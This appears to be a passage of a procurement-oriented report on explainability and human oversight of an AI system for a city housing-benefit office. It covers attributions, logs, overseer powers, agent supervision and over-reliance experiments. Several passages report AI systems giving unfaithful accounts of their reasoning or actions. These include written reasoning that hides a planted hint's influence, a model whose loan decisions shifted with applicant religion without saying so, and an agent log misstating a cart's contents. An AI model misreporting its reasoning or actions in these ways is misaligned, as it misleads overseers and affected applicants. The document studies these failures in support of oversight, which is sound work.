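Even a faithful attribution describes the model, not the applicant. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) used 24 datasets to compare the attributions of models that made identical predictions. In 35% of the comparisons, the models ranked the factors in substantially different orders. Two bidders' systems could therefore recommend refusing the same applicant but highlight different reasons, even if each attribution accurately described its own system. Caseworkers should not copy an attribution into a refusal letter as though it were the legal ground for the decision.

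**Counterfactuals** describe a change that would have altered the result. For example, the system would have recommended approval if the declared rent had been €60 lower. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates them as the explanations closest to what a rejected applicant can use, but also the most useful to anyone trying to game the system. They are easy to verify, because the city can change the rent and run the application again. But a true counterfactual can still mislead, because several changes might each reverse the result. Software that always displays the rent could hide that a different postcode would also have led to approval.

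**Similar cases** are past applications shown with their outcomes. They appeal to caseworkers, who are used to comparing files, but the software that finds the cases may measure similarity differently from the model that made the recommendation, and the old decisions may have been wrong. Buyers should ask whether the system used the displayed cases to make its recommendation or looked them up afterwards.

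**Cited sources** link a statement to a page of the file or a paragraph of the regulations. The cited page may not exist, may not support the statement, or may have played no part in the recommendation. The last fault does the least harm, because if the payslip contradicts the application form, the caseworker has a valid reason to investigate however the system reached its recommendation. For systems that work from documents, a citation she can open in one click is probably the most useful kind of explanation.

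### A language model's written reasoning

Large language models can also explain themselves in prose, which is easier to read than a table of attributions but can be just as unfaithful. Some suppliers calculate attributions first and have a language model turn them into sentences. Pratama and Tseng built such a system with a small model and gave it the four main factors behind a credit score. In the one case they audited, the model described three factors as raising the applicant's risk when the attributions showed that they lowered it. One case cannot establish an error rate, but it shows that a model can produce a wrong explanation from correct input. Pratama and Tseng conclude that a system must check the text after the model writes it.

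In other systems, a language model makes the recommendation and displays the reasoning it wrote while reaching it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested whether such reasoning reveals what influenced the answer. Young gave 12 openly available models multiple-choice questions with planted hints, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured a particular wrong option. When a hint changed a model's answer, the written reasoning acknowledged it in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. The average was 70% with this scoring method and 83% with another. A rougher keyword count found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Users often see only the final answer, so they would usually miss the hint's influence.

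In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in decisions closer to those of a benefits office. They had seven models decide on loans, job interviews and university admissions, and changed one detail of an application at a time. In one pair of loan applications, the only difference was a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, rejected one application, citing the applicant's debts, and approved the other despite the same debts. It didn't mention religion in either response. Across 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed with the applicant's religion.

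Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that tests with planted hints are too harsh. Any short text must leave things out, so they think reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, though they do not claim that all written reasoning is faithful. In some of the small models they tested, more than half of the texts that failed the hint test passed a different test of faithfulness. When they had models answer the same question repeatedly, the chance that at least one answer would mention the hint rose to about 90% in some settings but hardly changed for other kinds of hint.

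The distinction matters much less to the city than to researchers. If an applicant's religion or surname affected the recommendation, the caseworker needs to know, and an explanation that omits it is inadequate, whatever the reason for the omission. Written reasoning is also becoming less informative about how models work in general, because newer models can do more without writing it down. Buyers should treat written reasoning as statements to check against the file, not as a record of how the system reached its result.

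### Does the model itself have to be interpretable?

Some researchers conclude that consequential decisions call for models simple enough for people to read. Such a model might be a short list of rules, or a table that adds points for each missing document, so that the calculation is also the explanation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* summarises the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that interpretable models usually lose little accuracy, so the burden of proof should fall on anyone who claims otherwise. The standard example is a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia. Because people could read it, they noticed it had learned that asthma lowered the risk, a pattern that arose because hospitals had treated asthma patients more aggressively. An opaque model would have applied the same false rule to later patients without anyone noticing. *Epistemic Compression*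 (2026) also calls for interpretable models and adds that simple ones are easier to update when conditions change.

The ethicist Alex John London argues that tested accuracy matters more than explanations. Doctors prescribe drugs that work for reasons nobody fully understands, and a less accurate test can lead to deaths. *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation* similarly suggests that regulators could assess opaque tools on whether their use is justifiable. Critics answer that, unlike drugs, models can fail when moved to another hospital in the same city. Blackman and Veerapen reply that good documentation addresses this by letting a doctor compare a patient with the people in the training data. Their review of 34 publications found no consensus. They conclude that explanations are not necessary where a person makes the decision, but that the case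 against opaque systems acting alone is compelling.

In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) would test every tool thoroughly but still prefer a simple model where possible, because users who see a tool's reasons can catch failures that the tests missed. For example, a doctor might notice that the tool has treated a worrying laboratory result as harmless.

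A readable model can be only slightly less accurate than an opaque one. Selbæk and Hammer compared models on 13 real datasets using a score that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking. Four types of opaque model averaged 0.917, and a readable model that adds up the effect of each factor scored 0.900. These datasets contained numbers and categories. Reading scanned payslips is a different task, and a points table cannot do it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes attempts to trace what happens inside large models as still too immature to serve as proof of compliance.

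What the housing-benefit system should tell caseworkers depends on whether they can check its output themselves. If an opaque model flags a conflict between two income figures, a caseworker can open both documents, so tested performance and a citation are enough. If it flags an applicant as similar to past fraud cases, the file contains nothing she can check this against. For that part, the city has good reason to demand an interpretable model, or at least to make the bidder show on the city's own data how much less accurate an interpretable model would be. The city should also be wary of relying on Blackman and Veerapen's conclusion. It assumes that a person really decides, which is not fully true when caseworkers have time to read only 22 of their 50 daily files.

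### Notice of updates

Caseworkers learn from experience where a system tends to go wrong, and an update can suddenly make that knowledge out of date. They need notice before the change takes effect, and managers need it early enough to test the new version and object. A useful notice gives the date, the reason for the change and its effect on real cases. A general statement such as "We continuously improve our models" is inadequate. To show the effect, the supplier could run 500 old applications through both versions and report, for instance, that 35 recommendations changed, 28 of them from "approve" to "investigate", mostly for self-employed applicants. The supplier should also measure calibration again.

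Some systems change without a new version. ISO/IEC 12792 calls a system "evolutive" if its behaviour can change without any explicit action by the developer, for example because it stores information or learns from users' feedback. If the housing-benefit system learned from caseworkers' decisions, a month of hurried approvals could alter its later recommendations. The city should require bidders to disclose any such mechanism and whether it can be switched off.

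### Logs that let someone reconstruct a case

Logs matter most to people who were not there at the time, such as an auditor or a caseworker handling an appeal. Suppose the city refuses an application in January and the applicant appeals in September. A log that holds only the final decision is no use, and neither is one that holds the recommendation without the version of the model that made it. Abbasi and colleagues list inputs, outputs, reasons and model versions among the things a buyer can require a system to log. For this case, the log should hold:

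- the documents, and the figures the system extracted from them
- the recommendation, with the confidence and reasons that appeared on the screen
- the versions of the model and of the benefit rules
- the caseworker's decision, with the time and her reasons

The system should save its original explanation for the appeal instead of generating it again. LIME relies on random variations, so a second run can give a different answer, and a language model may write a new justification. The contract should also set a retention period longer than the city's appeal deadlines, which may exceed the AI Act's six-month minimum.

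### Two versions of the caseworker's screen

The table shows how the same recommendation might appear on a poor screen and on a good one.

| Part of the screen | Poor version | Good version |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | "Investigate: elevated risk" | "Investigate: two income figures conflict" |
| Confidence | "90%" | "150 of the last 200 recommendations marked like this were right" |
| Reasons | "The applicant's financial profile shows inconsistencies" | "Application form, page 2: €1,450 a month. October payslip: €1,720", with a link to each page |
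| What would change the result | Nothing | "If €270 of the October pay was a one-off bonus: approve" |
| Limits | "AI can make mistakes" | "Page 3 of the bank statement was unreadable" |
| Updates | Nothing | "New model since 1 December", with a link to what changed |

The poor version is true, but it leaves the caseworker to either search the whole file for an inconsistency it doesn't name or accept the recommendation. The good version takes a few seconds longer to read and gives her one question to ask the applicant.

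Adding information to the screen would not necessarily improve it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reports that extra explanations can overwhelm users, and that studies disagree about which ones help. It also suggests that people who know their field well rely less on explanations of single cases, because they can judge the raw data, and care more about how the model works overall. An experienced caseworker may therefore need only the links to the documents and the system's track record, while a new colleague may also want the benefit rule written out. Caseworkers have nine minutes per application, so the full list of attributions and the accuracy tables belong behind a link or in the manual.

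## What must an overseer be able to do?

A caseworker overseeing an AI system needs both the facts on screen and ways to act on them. The oversight functions in Article 14 of the AI Act range from understanding a system's limits to stopping it. The contents list that DIN published for the draft oversight standard, prEN 18229-3, has separate headings for disregarding, overriding, reversing and moving to a safe state. Even if a supplier builds a feature for each function, the system may still be impossible to oversee, because each function also depends on how the buyer organises the work and what it allows its staff to do.

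### From understanding limits to a safe stop

A caseworker needs permission to treat a file as if the system had made no recommendation when a warning about one of the system's known limits appears on it. If the only warning is on page 60 of a manual she signed for on her first day, the city can prove it informed her, but she will not remember the warning when a handwritten tenancy agreement appears on her screen.

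Monitoring means watching how the system behaves over time and across cases. A caseworker who handles 50 of the day's 400 applications can't notice that recommended refusals of self-employed applicants have doubled. Somebody needs a dashboard that breaks down recommendations and overrides by type of case, a few hours a week to study it, and a contact at the supplier who has to respond. The buyer isn't really monitoring the system if only the supplier can see the dashboard, or if the manager responsible for it never has time to open it.

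A caseworker can use the reasons and links on the screen to interpret an output only if she can open the documents behind them. For example, a link to a payslip is useless if it leads to a tax database she does not have permission to access.

Disregarding an output means deciding the case as though the output did not exist. This is difficult once an overseer has read it, because a recommendation works as an anchor. Sterz and colleagues explain that people then become selectively aware of information that fits the anchor. The software can help by hiding the recommendation until she has recorded her own view. She can't realistically disregard it if the decision form comes pre-filled with the recommended outcome, or if her manager treats frequent disagreement with the system as poor performance.

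Overriding means replacing the recommended outcome before it takes effect. The caseworker must be able to choose any outcome the law allows, including ones the system never recommends, such as a partial award. Overriding should also take about as long as agreeing. If accepting takes one click and overriding requires a ten-minute form and a supervisor's signature, most people with a queue of files will accept. Sterz and colleagues warn that overseers who have to file a report after an override may hold back from overriding when they think they could not explain it well. The city still needs some record of overrides to learn from them. A short list of reasons with an optional comment would probably be enough.

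Reversing a decision means undoing it after it has taken effect. In the benefits office, somebody has to reopen the case, correct the payment, write to the applicant and inform any other office that acted on the decision. A "reverse" button that only changes the status in the supplier's software does none of this. The city must also be able to reverse decisions in bulk. If it discovers in March that the system has been misreading one bank's statements since January, it has to find every affected application in the logs, and somebody needs the legal power to reopen closed cases.

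A safe state is one in which the system can do no further harm, and switching everything off does not always achieve that. For the city, it could mean that recommendations stop, applications keep arriving in a queue that caseworkers can open, and payments they have already approved still go out. An overseer cannot use the stop function if only the supplier can trigger it, or if the only official authorized to use it is on leave.

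### What makes an overseer effective

The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), also judges oversight by its effect on outcomes. Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions: causal power (the means to intervene), epistemic access (knowing enough), self-control, and fitting intentions (wanting to do the job properly). A caseworker lacks causal power if the refusal letter goes out before she sees the file. Epistemic access does not require perfect knowledge. She can lose self-control even when she is not tired, if the work is dull enough to make a normal person's mind wander. Fitting intentions include giving due weight to other people's interests while reducing the risks.

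Each condition is a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the setting. Fitting intentions are at particular risk when the overseer also uses the system, as the city's caseworkers do. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who must invite only the best candidates and also correct unfair scores, which may mean inviting people who look weaker. A caseworker whose office counts closed files has a similar conflict, because careful checks reduce the number of files she can close.

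Sterz and colleagues also consider causal power, epistemic access and self-control necessary for moral responsibility. A city that deprives its caseworkers of any of the three cannot fairly blame them for the results. People in that position seem to sense this. In the experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash than participants with one.

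*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to how overseers notice errors. The theory separates two things that a count of caught errors combines: sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell wrong outputs from right ones, and response bias, which is how readily she reports an error on a given amount of evidence.

Suppose 20 of 400 recommendations are wrong, and two caseworkers each review all 400. Maria flags 14 of the errors and 19 of the 380 correct recommendations. Jonas flags 18 of the errors, but also 71 correct recommendations. The usual measure of sensitivity is

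d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Maria's rates are 70% and 5%, and Jonas's are 90% and about 19%. Both come out at a d′ of about 2.17, so they are equally good at telling right from wrong. Jonas is simply quicker to object.

Response bias and low sensitivity need different remedies. The city can shift response bias by telling staff to query anything doubtful, but this will lead to needless checks. Raising sensitivity takes better information, more time or more expertise. Gaube and colleagues break the task down further: the relevant cues must be available, and the overseer must notice them and interpret them correctly. A city whose caseworkers miss errors should find out which of these conditions is not being met before it pays for a new screen.

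The same account covers unfair outputs, but Langer and colleagues point out that the overseer then needs a standard of fairness to judge against. For some standards she also needs many cases, because she cannot tell from a single file whether the system recommends refusal more often for one group of applicants than for another with the same finances.

### Review, alerts and continuous monitoring

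DIN's contents list names the draft standard's three categories of oversight measure without defining them. In the benefits office they could work like this:

| Measure | In the housing-benefit office | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective review | A senior caseworker re-decides a sample of last week's files | Reversible decisions, and patterns across many cases | Some applicants have already gone without rent money |
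| Alert-triggered intervention | The software holds a file when two income figures conflict, and a caseworker decides | Problems that software can recognise | Nobody looks at errors that raise no alert |
| Continuous monitoring | A supervisor watches refusal rates during the day and can pause the system | Sudden failures that affect many files | Attention fades when little happens |

Most buyers will need both alerts and retrospective review. Alerts take little staff time, but they find only the kinds of error that somebody anticipated, so the city also needs to review past files that raised no alert.

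Overseers who review an AI system's work afterwards may not be able to tell whether their feedback changes anything. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors at a German university for three months while they reviewed an AI learning assistant's chats with 159 statistics students. Each tutor gave feedback on at least five conversations a week. They found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their feedback made any difference, understandably, since it went into the assistant only once during the study. A redesigned interface that let them filter conversations and share them with one another made the work more stimulating and sociable, but they were still unsure whether it had any effect. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface cannot make up for a missing link between an overseer's intervention and the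 system's behaviour. A city that asks caseworkers to report errors should therefore tell them what happened to each report.

The study also draws on a distinction between people "in the loop" and "on the loop". The process cannot produce a decision without the person in the loop. Someone on the loop stands outside the process and can correct it. On this view, a caseworker who confirms every recommendation as a matter of routine is only a step that decisions must pass through.

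Gaube and colleagues would divide oversight among people with different roles. Caseworkers correct single outputs in real time, developers look for trends and retrain or redesign the system, and compliance officers enforce the law and the contract. Adding overseers does not necessarily increase oversight. When the researchers applied their planning template to a hiring system, they found a risk that responsibility would become diffuse between two designated overseers.

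### Workload and reaction time

Suppose that, after breaks, phone calls and meetings, each of the city's eight caseworkers has six hours a day for applications. Together they have 48 hours, or 7.2 minutes for each of the 400 applications. Suppose also that a screen with linked sources shortens a proper check from 20 minutes, the time it takes to read the whole file carefully, to 12. The caseworkers can then check 240 applications a day, and the other 160 go through unchecked. Checking all 400 would take 80 hours a day, which would require 14 caseworkers.

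Spreading the time evenly would give every application 60% of a proper check, which might leave out the bank statement that contains the error. The city would do better to check some files fully and choose them well. If it picked 240 at random, they would include about 12 of the day's 20 wrong recommendations, and a caseworker with Maria's 70% hit rate would catch about eight. If it instead checks all 120 recommended refusals, which do the most harm when they are wrong, half of the checking time remains. It can use that time for files with a warning and a random sample of the rest, where nobody would otherwise find errors.

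The city also needs this calculation to plan for stopping the system. Without recommendations, eight caseworkers spending 20 minutes per file can decide 144 applications a day, so the backlog grows by 256 a day. Sterz and colleagues would not call this stop button a pseudo-option, because it works, but managers will hesitate to press it unless the city has arranged extra staff or provisional payments beforehand.

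Alerts can overload people too. If the system raises 200 alerts a day and each takes 12 minutes, they use up 40 of the 48 available hours.

An overseer needs enough time to notice a problem, understand it, decide and act before the output causes harm. If refusal letters go out at five o'clock, a caseworker has hours. If the system freezes payments the moment it suspects fraud, the applicant loses the money before anyone opens the file, and an extra overseer would not help. The city could delay each freeze by two working days so that a caseworker can confirm it first, or forbid the system to freeze payments at all. Sometimes no delay is possible, as with a machine that could injure someone within milliseconds. The draft standard has a heading for cases in which real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. In these cases, automatic safeguards have to act first, and people can only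 review the event afterwards. If that leaves too much risk, the buyer should not automate the step.

### The case against relying on overseers

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Ben Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and related documents that call for human oversight. Some restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, some stress that staff keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" human input. Green argues that all three approaches assume people can reliably spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, and that the evidence mostly contradicts this assumption. He also argues that requiring oversight does harm, because it gives officials a reason to adopt systems they would otherwise have to reject.

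Green's main example is a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling on COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The court was worried about the tool's errors and about due process, but it allowed judges to consult the scores as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence in question, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular because a score that may not change any sentence has no purpose, while the court's worries remain if scores do change sentences.

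Oversight requirements can also shift blame onto the overseer. In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a man after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the technology and the police chief all blamed the investigators, although the chief himself had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. In a 2019 article, M. C. Elish calls the overseer's position in such cases a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, and an overseer can absorb the blame for a failure and protect the organisation that chose the technology. If the housing-benefit system wrongly recommends a refusal, the log will record that a caseworker confirmed it, but not that she had 7.2 minutes for a 12-minute check.

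Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed, citing studies in which operators did catch automated errors. Green himself mentions one in which staff screening child-welfare reports in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes. The four conditions are in effect an attempt to specify when overseers can do this. Gaube and colleagues accept that overseers can become scapegoats and that their presence alone can create an illusion of control. They propose giving developers, managers and compliance officers defined oversight duties as well.

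Neither reply fully meets Green's objection. He argues that even perfect error-catching would not justify a system that violates rights, and that it would make such a system harder to oppose. He therefore proposes institutional oversight, in which an agency has to justify the system before adopting it:

1. The agency asks whether the use is acceptable at all. If it is, the role of the algorithm depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm has proved in rigorous tests.
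2. If people and the algorithm are to work together, the agency shows by experiment that staff can oversee it and that it improves their decisions. Green suggests starting with laypeople in a laboratory and then testing practitioners.
3. The agency publishes its reasoning, and the public or an elected body has to approve it. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's consent before they use surveillance technology.

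Under this scheme, software that has passed such tests could add up the income on payslips largely by itself, and Green notes that too much human involvement in that task might make the results worse. Deciding whether hardship justifies an exception takes discretion, so people would make that decision by default, and the system would get a role only if experiments showed a benefit.

A small city may have no one who can run the experiments Green proposes, and laboratory results may not hold in an office with a growing queue, which is partly why he also wants monitoring after adoption. But his central demand, that the buyer show its staff can oversee the system, fits easily into a purchase. The city can ask in its needs assessment whether staff can do this, and test the answer before it accepts the system. Green would still hold individual staff accountable, but only after considering whether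 anyone could reasonably have expected them to do the job.

### When the system is an agent

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps and chooses its own actions. Suppose the supplier offers the city, as an upgrade, an agent that requests missing documents from applicants, looks up employers in a register, updates the file and drafts the letter. At 15 actions per application, it would take 6,000 actions a day. If the caseworkers did nothing but check these actions, they would have under 29 seconds for each.

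*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that people cannot supervise agents reliably in this way. Agents produce plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can review them, and users who must keep granting permission develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention. Long use of automation also erodes the skills that oversight requires. This is a position paper that draws on other people's research, but recent experiments support parts of it.

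In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. Although the researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality, participants resolved only 28 of these 71 defects. In 79% of the cases where they failed, they rated their confidence that the solution met all requirements at four or five out of five.

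Time spent on a task distinguished success from failure much better than confidence did. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing during successful tasks, probably because they were reading or thinking. An employer that measures attention by counting clicks could therefore draw the wrong conclusion.

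A visible failure made participants more careful, but apparently not for long. They resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task just before had an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a faultless task came in between. These numbers are small and the tasks differed in difficulty, though the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. This suggests that one alarming error will not keep the city's caseworkers alert for the next two months.

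Showing people everything the agent did is not a good solution either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, of an agent that operates a web browser. The agent displayed a running account of its steps with summaries and screenshots, which participants found long-winded. On one task, working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. On another, the agent's log listed three items in a shopping cart that contained two, and the participant believed the log.

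The researchers then built an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly improved, and when they missed an error they were more confident than before. When they accepted wrong answers, they often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. A buyer should therefore be careful with a demonstration in which users say that seeing the agent's steps reassures them.

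Results look better when people take part in decisions as the agent makes them. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) compared an ordinary spreadsheet agent with one that divides its work into steps users can inspect and change. The 16 participants detected errors that a review of the finished spreadsheet would have missed, and they understood the task better. But this requires the user's attention throughout, which the city hoped to save, and confirming every step of 400 applications would bring back approval fatigue.

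How well a caseworker can oversee the agent therefore depends largely on where it pauses. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) models and tests how often an agent should ask for confirmation. In one of its tasks, users watched a simulated agent fill a shopping cart and looked for errors at each checkpoint. Fixed intervals are easy to specify, but they ignore how much harm a step can do. The city could let the agent read files and search the register freely, and require a caseworker's confirmation before it sends a letter, changes a payment or deletes anything. A letter to a landlord about a tenant's debts can't be unsent, so a caseworker needs to be able to stop such actions before they happen.

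Some of an agent's most important choices never appear as actions to approve. If an applicant's October payslip is missing, the agent might assume the same income as in September. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for monitoring software that looks for such choices, including assumptions the agent made when its instructions were incomplete and departures from what the user asked for. The software also has to locate the evidence so that a person can verify the finding. The city could likewise require its supplier to provide a short list for each application of what the agent assumed, with a link to the page where the information was missing.

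## How often do people over-rely on AI outputs, and what reduces it?

The rate of over-reliance varies from job to job. In experiments, reviewers have corrected between one in five and four in five wrong outputs, depending on their experience and the kind of error. A city can't look up how well its own caseworkers will do, but the experiments show which errors people tend to miss and which remedies are worth paying for.

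### Why agreement is a poor measure

The agreement rate, the share of recommendations that caseworkers accept, is the easiest figure to collect, but it doesn't show whether they catch the system's errors. Suppose the housing-benefit system is right on 360 of 400 applications, and two caseworkers, Anna and Ben, each review all 400 and overrule 28. Anna overrules 28 of the 40 wrong recommendations, while Ben overrules 28 right ones and accepts all 40 wrong ones. Both have an agreement rate of 93%, but Anna makes 388 right decisions and Ben makes 332. A high rate doesn't prove over-reliance either, because a perfect reviewer would agree with a 99% accurate system 99% of the time.

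Better measures treat right and wrong outputs separately, so somebody has to establish the right answers independently. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, call the share of wrong suggestions that people accept "undercorrection" (over-reliance) and the share of right suggestions that they reject "overcorrection" (under-reliance).

Undercorrection, or accepting a wrong output, does not by itself show that the system influenced the decision, since a caseworker who accepts a wrong refusal might have made the same mistake alone. To find out, researchers record her judgement before she sees the output. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, describes counting the cases in which a person was right at first and then switched to the system's wrong answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues,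 2026) measures how often people who start out wrong adopt right advice and how often people who start out right resist wrong advice.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that audit software, distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the tool did not flag it. For example, a caseworker might not check a forged payslip because the housing-benefit system raised no warning about it.

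### The accuracy of the final decision

Three numbers determine how accurate decisions are after review. Let *a* be the system's accuracy, *u* the share of right outputs that reviewers wrongly reject, and *c* the share of wrong outputs that they correct. The accuracy of the final decision is

a(1 − u) + (1 − a)c

The first term counts the correct outputs that reviewers keep, and the second counts the wrong outputs that they correct. A caseworker who changes a wrong "refuse" to an equally wrong "investigate" has noticed the error but not corrected it, so the case does not count towards *c*.

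Suppose a city's system is 90% accurate and caseworkers wrongly reject 3% of its right outputs. If they correct 40% of the wrong ones, the final accuracy is 0.90 × 0.97 + 0.10 × 0.40, or 91.3%. If they correct only 10%, it is 88.3%, and the city would have made fewer mistakes by accepting every recommendation. Review improves accuracy only if *c* is greater than *ua*/(1 − *a*), where *a* is the system's accuracy, *u* is the share of right outputs that caseworkers reject, and *c* is the share of wrong outputs that they correct. In this example, they must correct more than 27% of the wrong outputs. The city can measure *u* and *c* by testing caseworkers on files with known answers before it accepts the system.

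Rejecting correct outputs can quickly outweigh the benefit of catching errors, because most outputs are correct. With a 90% accurate system, one extra percentage point of *u* cancels out nine points of *c*. This applies even to a good reviewer. Maria, the caseworker who flagged 14 of 20 errors and 19 of 380 correct recommendations, would have made 375 right decisions if she had overruled everything she flagged, five fewer than the system alone. Her flags are still valuable if each one leads to a careful second look rather than an automatic reversal.

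The formula also treats all errors alike, although wrongly refusing a tenant usually does more harm than sending an unnecessary query, so the city should apply it separately to each kind of recommendation. If all 20 errors are among 120 recommended refusals, the system is only 83% accurate on refusals, and reviewing them improves accuracy if caseworkers correct more than 15% of the errors.

### Experiments on over-reliance

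Researchers were studying over-reliance before ChatGPT came out in 2022. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online participants to predict the behaviour of criminal defendants with the help of a risk score. The participants' predictions were less accurate than the score, and they could not judge how accurate their own predictions or the score were.

Beck and colleagues ran a much larger experiment with 2,784 online workers in the United States. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted. The researchers had written the figures themselves, and four of the seven that counted towards the results were wrong. Participants caught 82% of typing errors, such as a wrong digit, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting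 rules. In a benefits office, a misread rent figure resembles a typing error, while a misapplied rule on shared households resembles the errors that participants mostly missed. The misapplied rule is probably worse, because the system may repeat it in every similar file.

The experiment also tested what happens when disagreeing takes more work. Half of the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. They made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites as an example of how mental shortcuts contribute to automation bias. But they also rejected fewer right figures, so their accuracy was no lower, at 68% compared with 66% for the others. Participants' attitudes had a clearer effect. Those who were more favourable towards AI accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate overall.

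A biased AI system can influence professionals' decisions even when they don't follow its recommendations closely. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) studied 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Participants saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose between the two in each pair. Some decided alone. Others saw recommendations from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told these participants which system they had and warned that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate.

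Participants followed both systems equally often. Those who decided alone somewhat favoured women, while those who used the generic system discriminated against women. When the system graded one applicant clearly above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that this was algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take an algorithm's advice, not automation bias. For a buyer, this means that a low agreement rate does not prevent discrimination, since a weak influence on many decisions can still change who gets the job.

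Participants in another hiring experiment deferred to AI much more. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people selected candidates with help from simulated language models, some of them racially biased. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, people chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one. With a severely biased system, they chose its preferred candidates about 90% of the time. The candidates were equally qualified, so participants had little reason to reject any single recommendation. That may explain part of the difference from the European experiment, whose applicants differed in education, income and interview scores.

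Officials may also follow advice selectively. Gaudeul and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, which reports that officials who deal directly with the public trust AI recommendations that confirm their professional judgement. A caseworker who already suspects self-employed applicants might therefore accept a wrong recommendation to investigate one of them but question the same recommendation for a salaried employee, and an average rate of agreement with the AI would not show the difference.

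Some of the largest measured effects come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. The rate fell from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones. The city's caseworkers would need to correct 27% of wrong outputs, and only the very experienced radiologists did better than that.

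Wrong AI advice can also leave people worse off than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Correct advice made an accurate decision about ten times as likely, but wrong advice made participants significantly less accurate than having no advice. The review also reports that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify.

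### When people reject good advice

Chanda and colleagues found both kinds of mistake in a group of 46 dermatology physicians, who each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. The physicians first answered alone, then could revise each answer after seeing the answer and cited sources from CORA, a language-model assistant. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They adopted CORA's answer in 64.3% of cases where they had started out wrong and CORA was right, and kept their own in 64.6% of cases where they had started out right and CORA was wrong.

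We can also apply the formula to the published counts. CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The physicians answered wrongly in 67 of those 644 cases, so *u* was about 10%. They answered correctly in 31 of the 92 cases where CORA was wrong, so *c* was about 34%. In total they made 608 right decisions, well above the 521 they made alone but 36 fewer than if they had accepted every CORA answer. At that rate of under-reliance, they would have had to correct about 73% of CORA's errors to match its accuracy.

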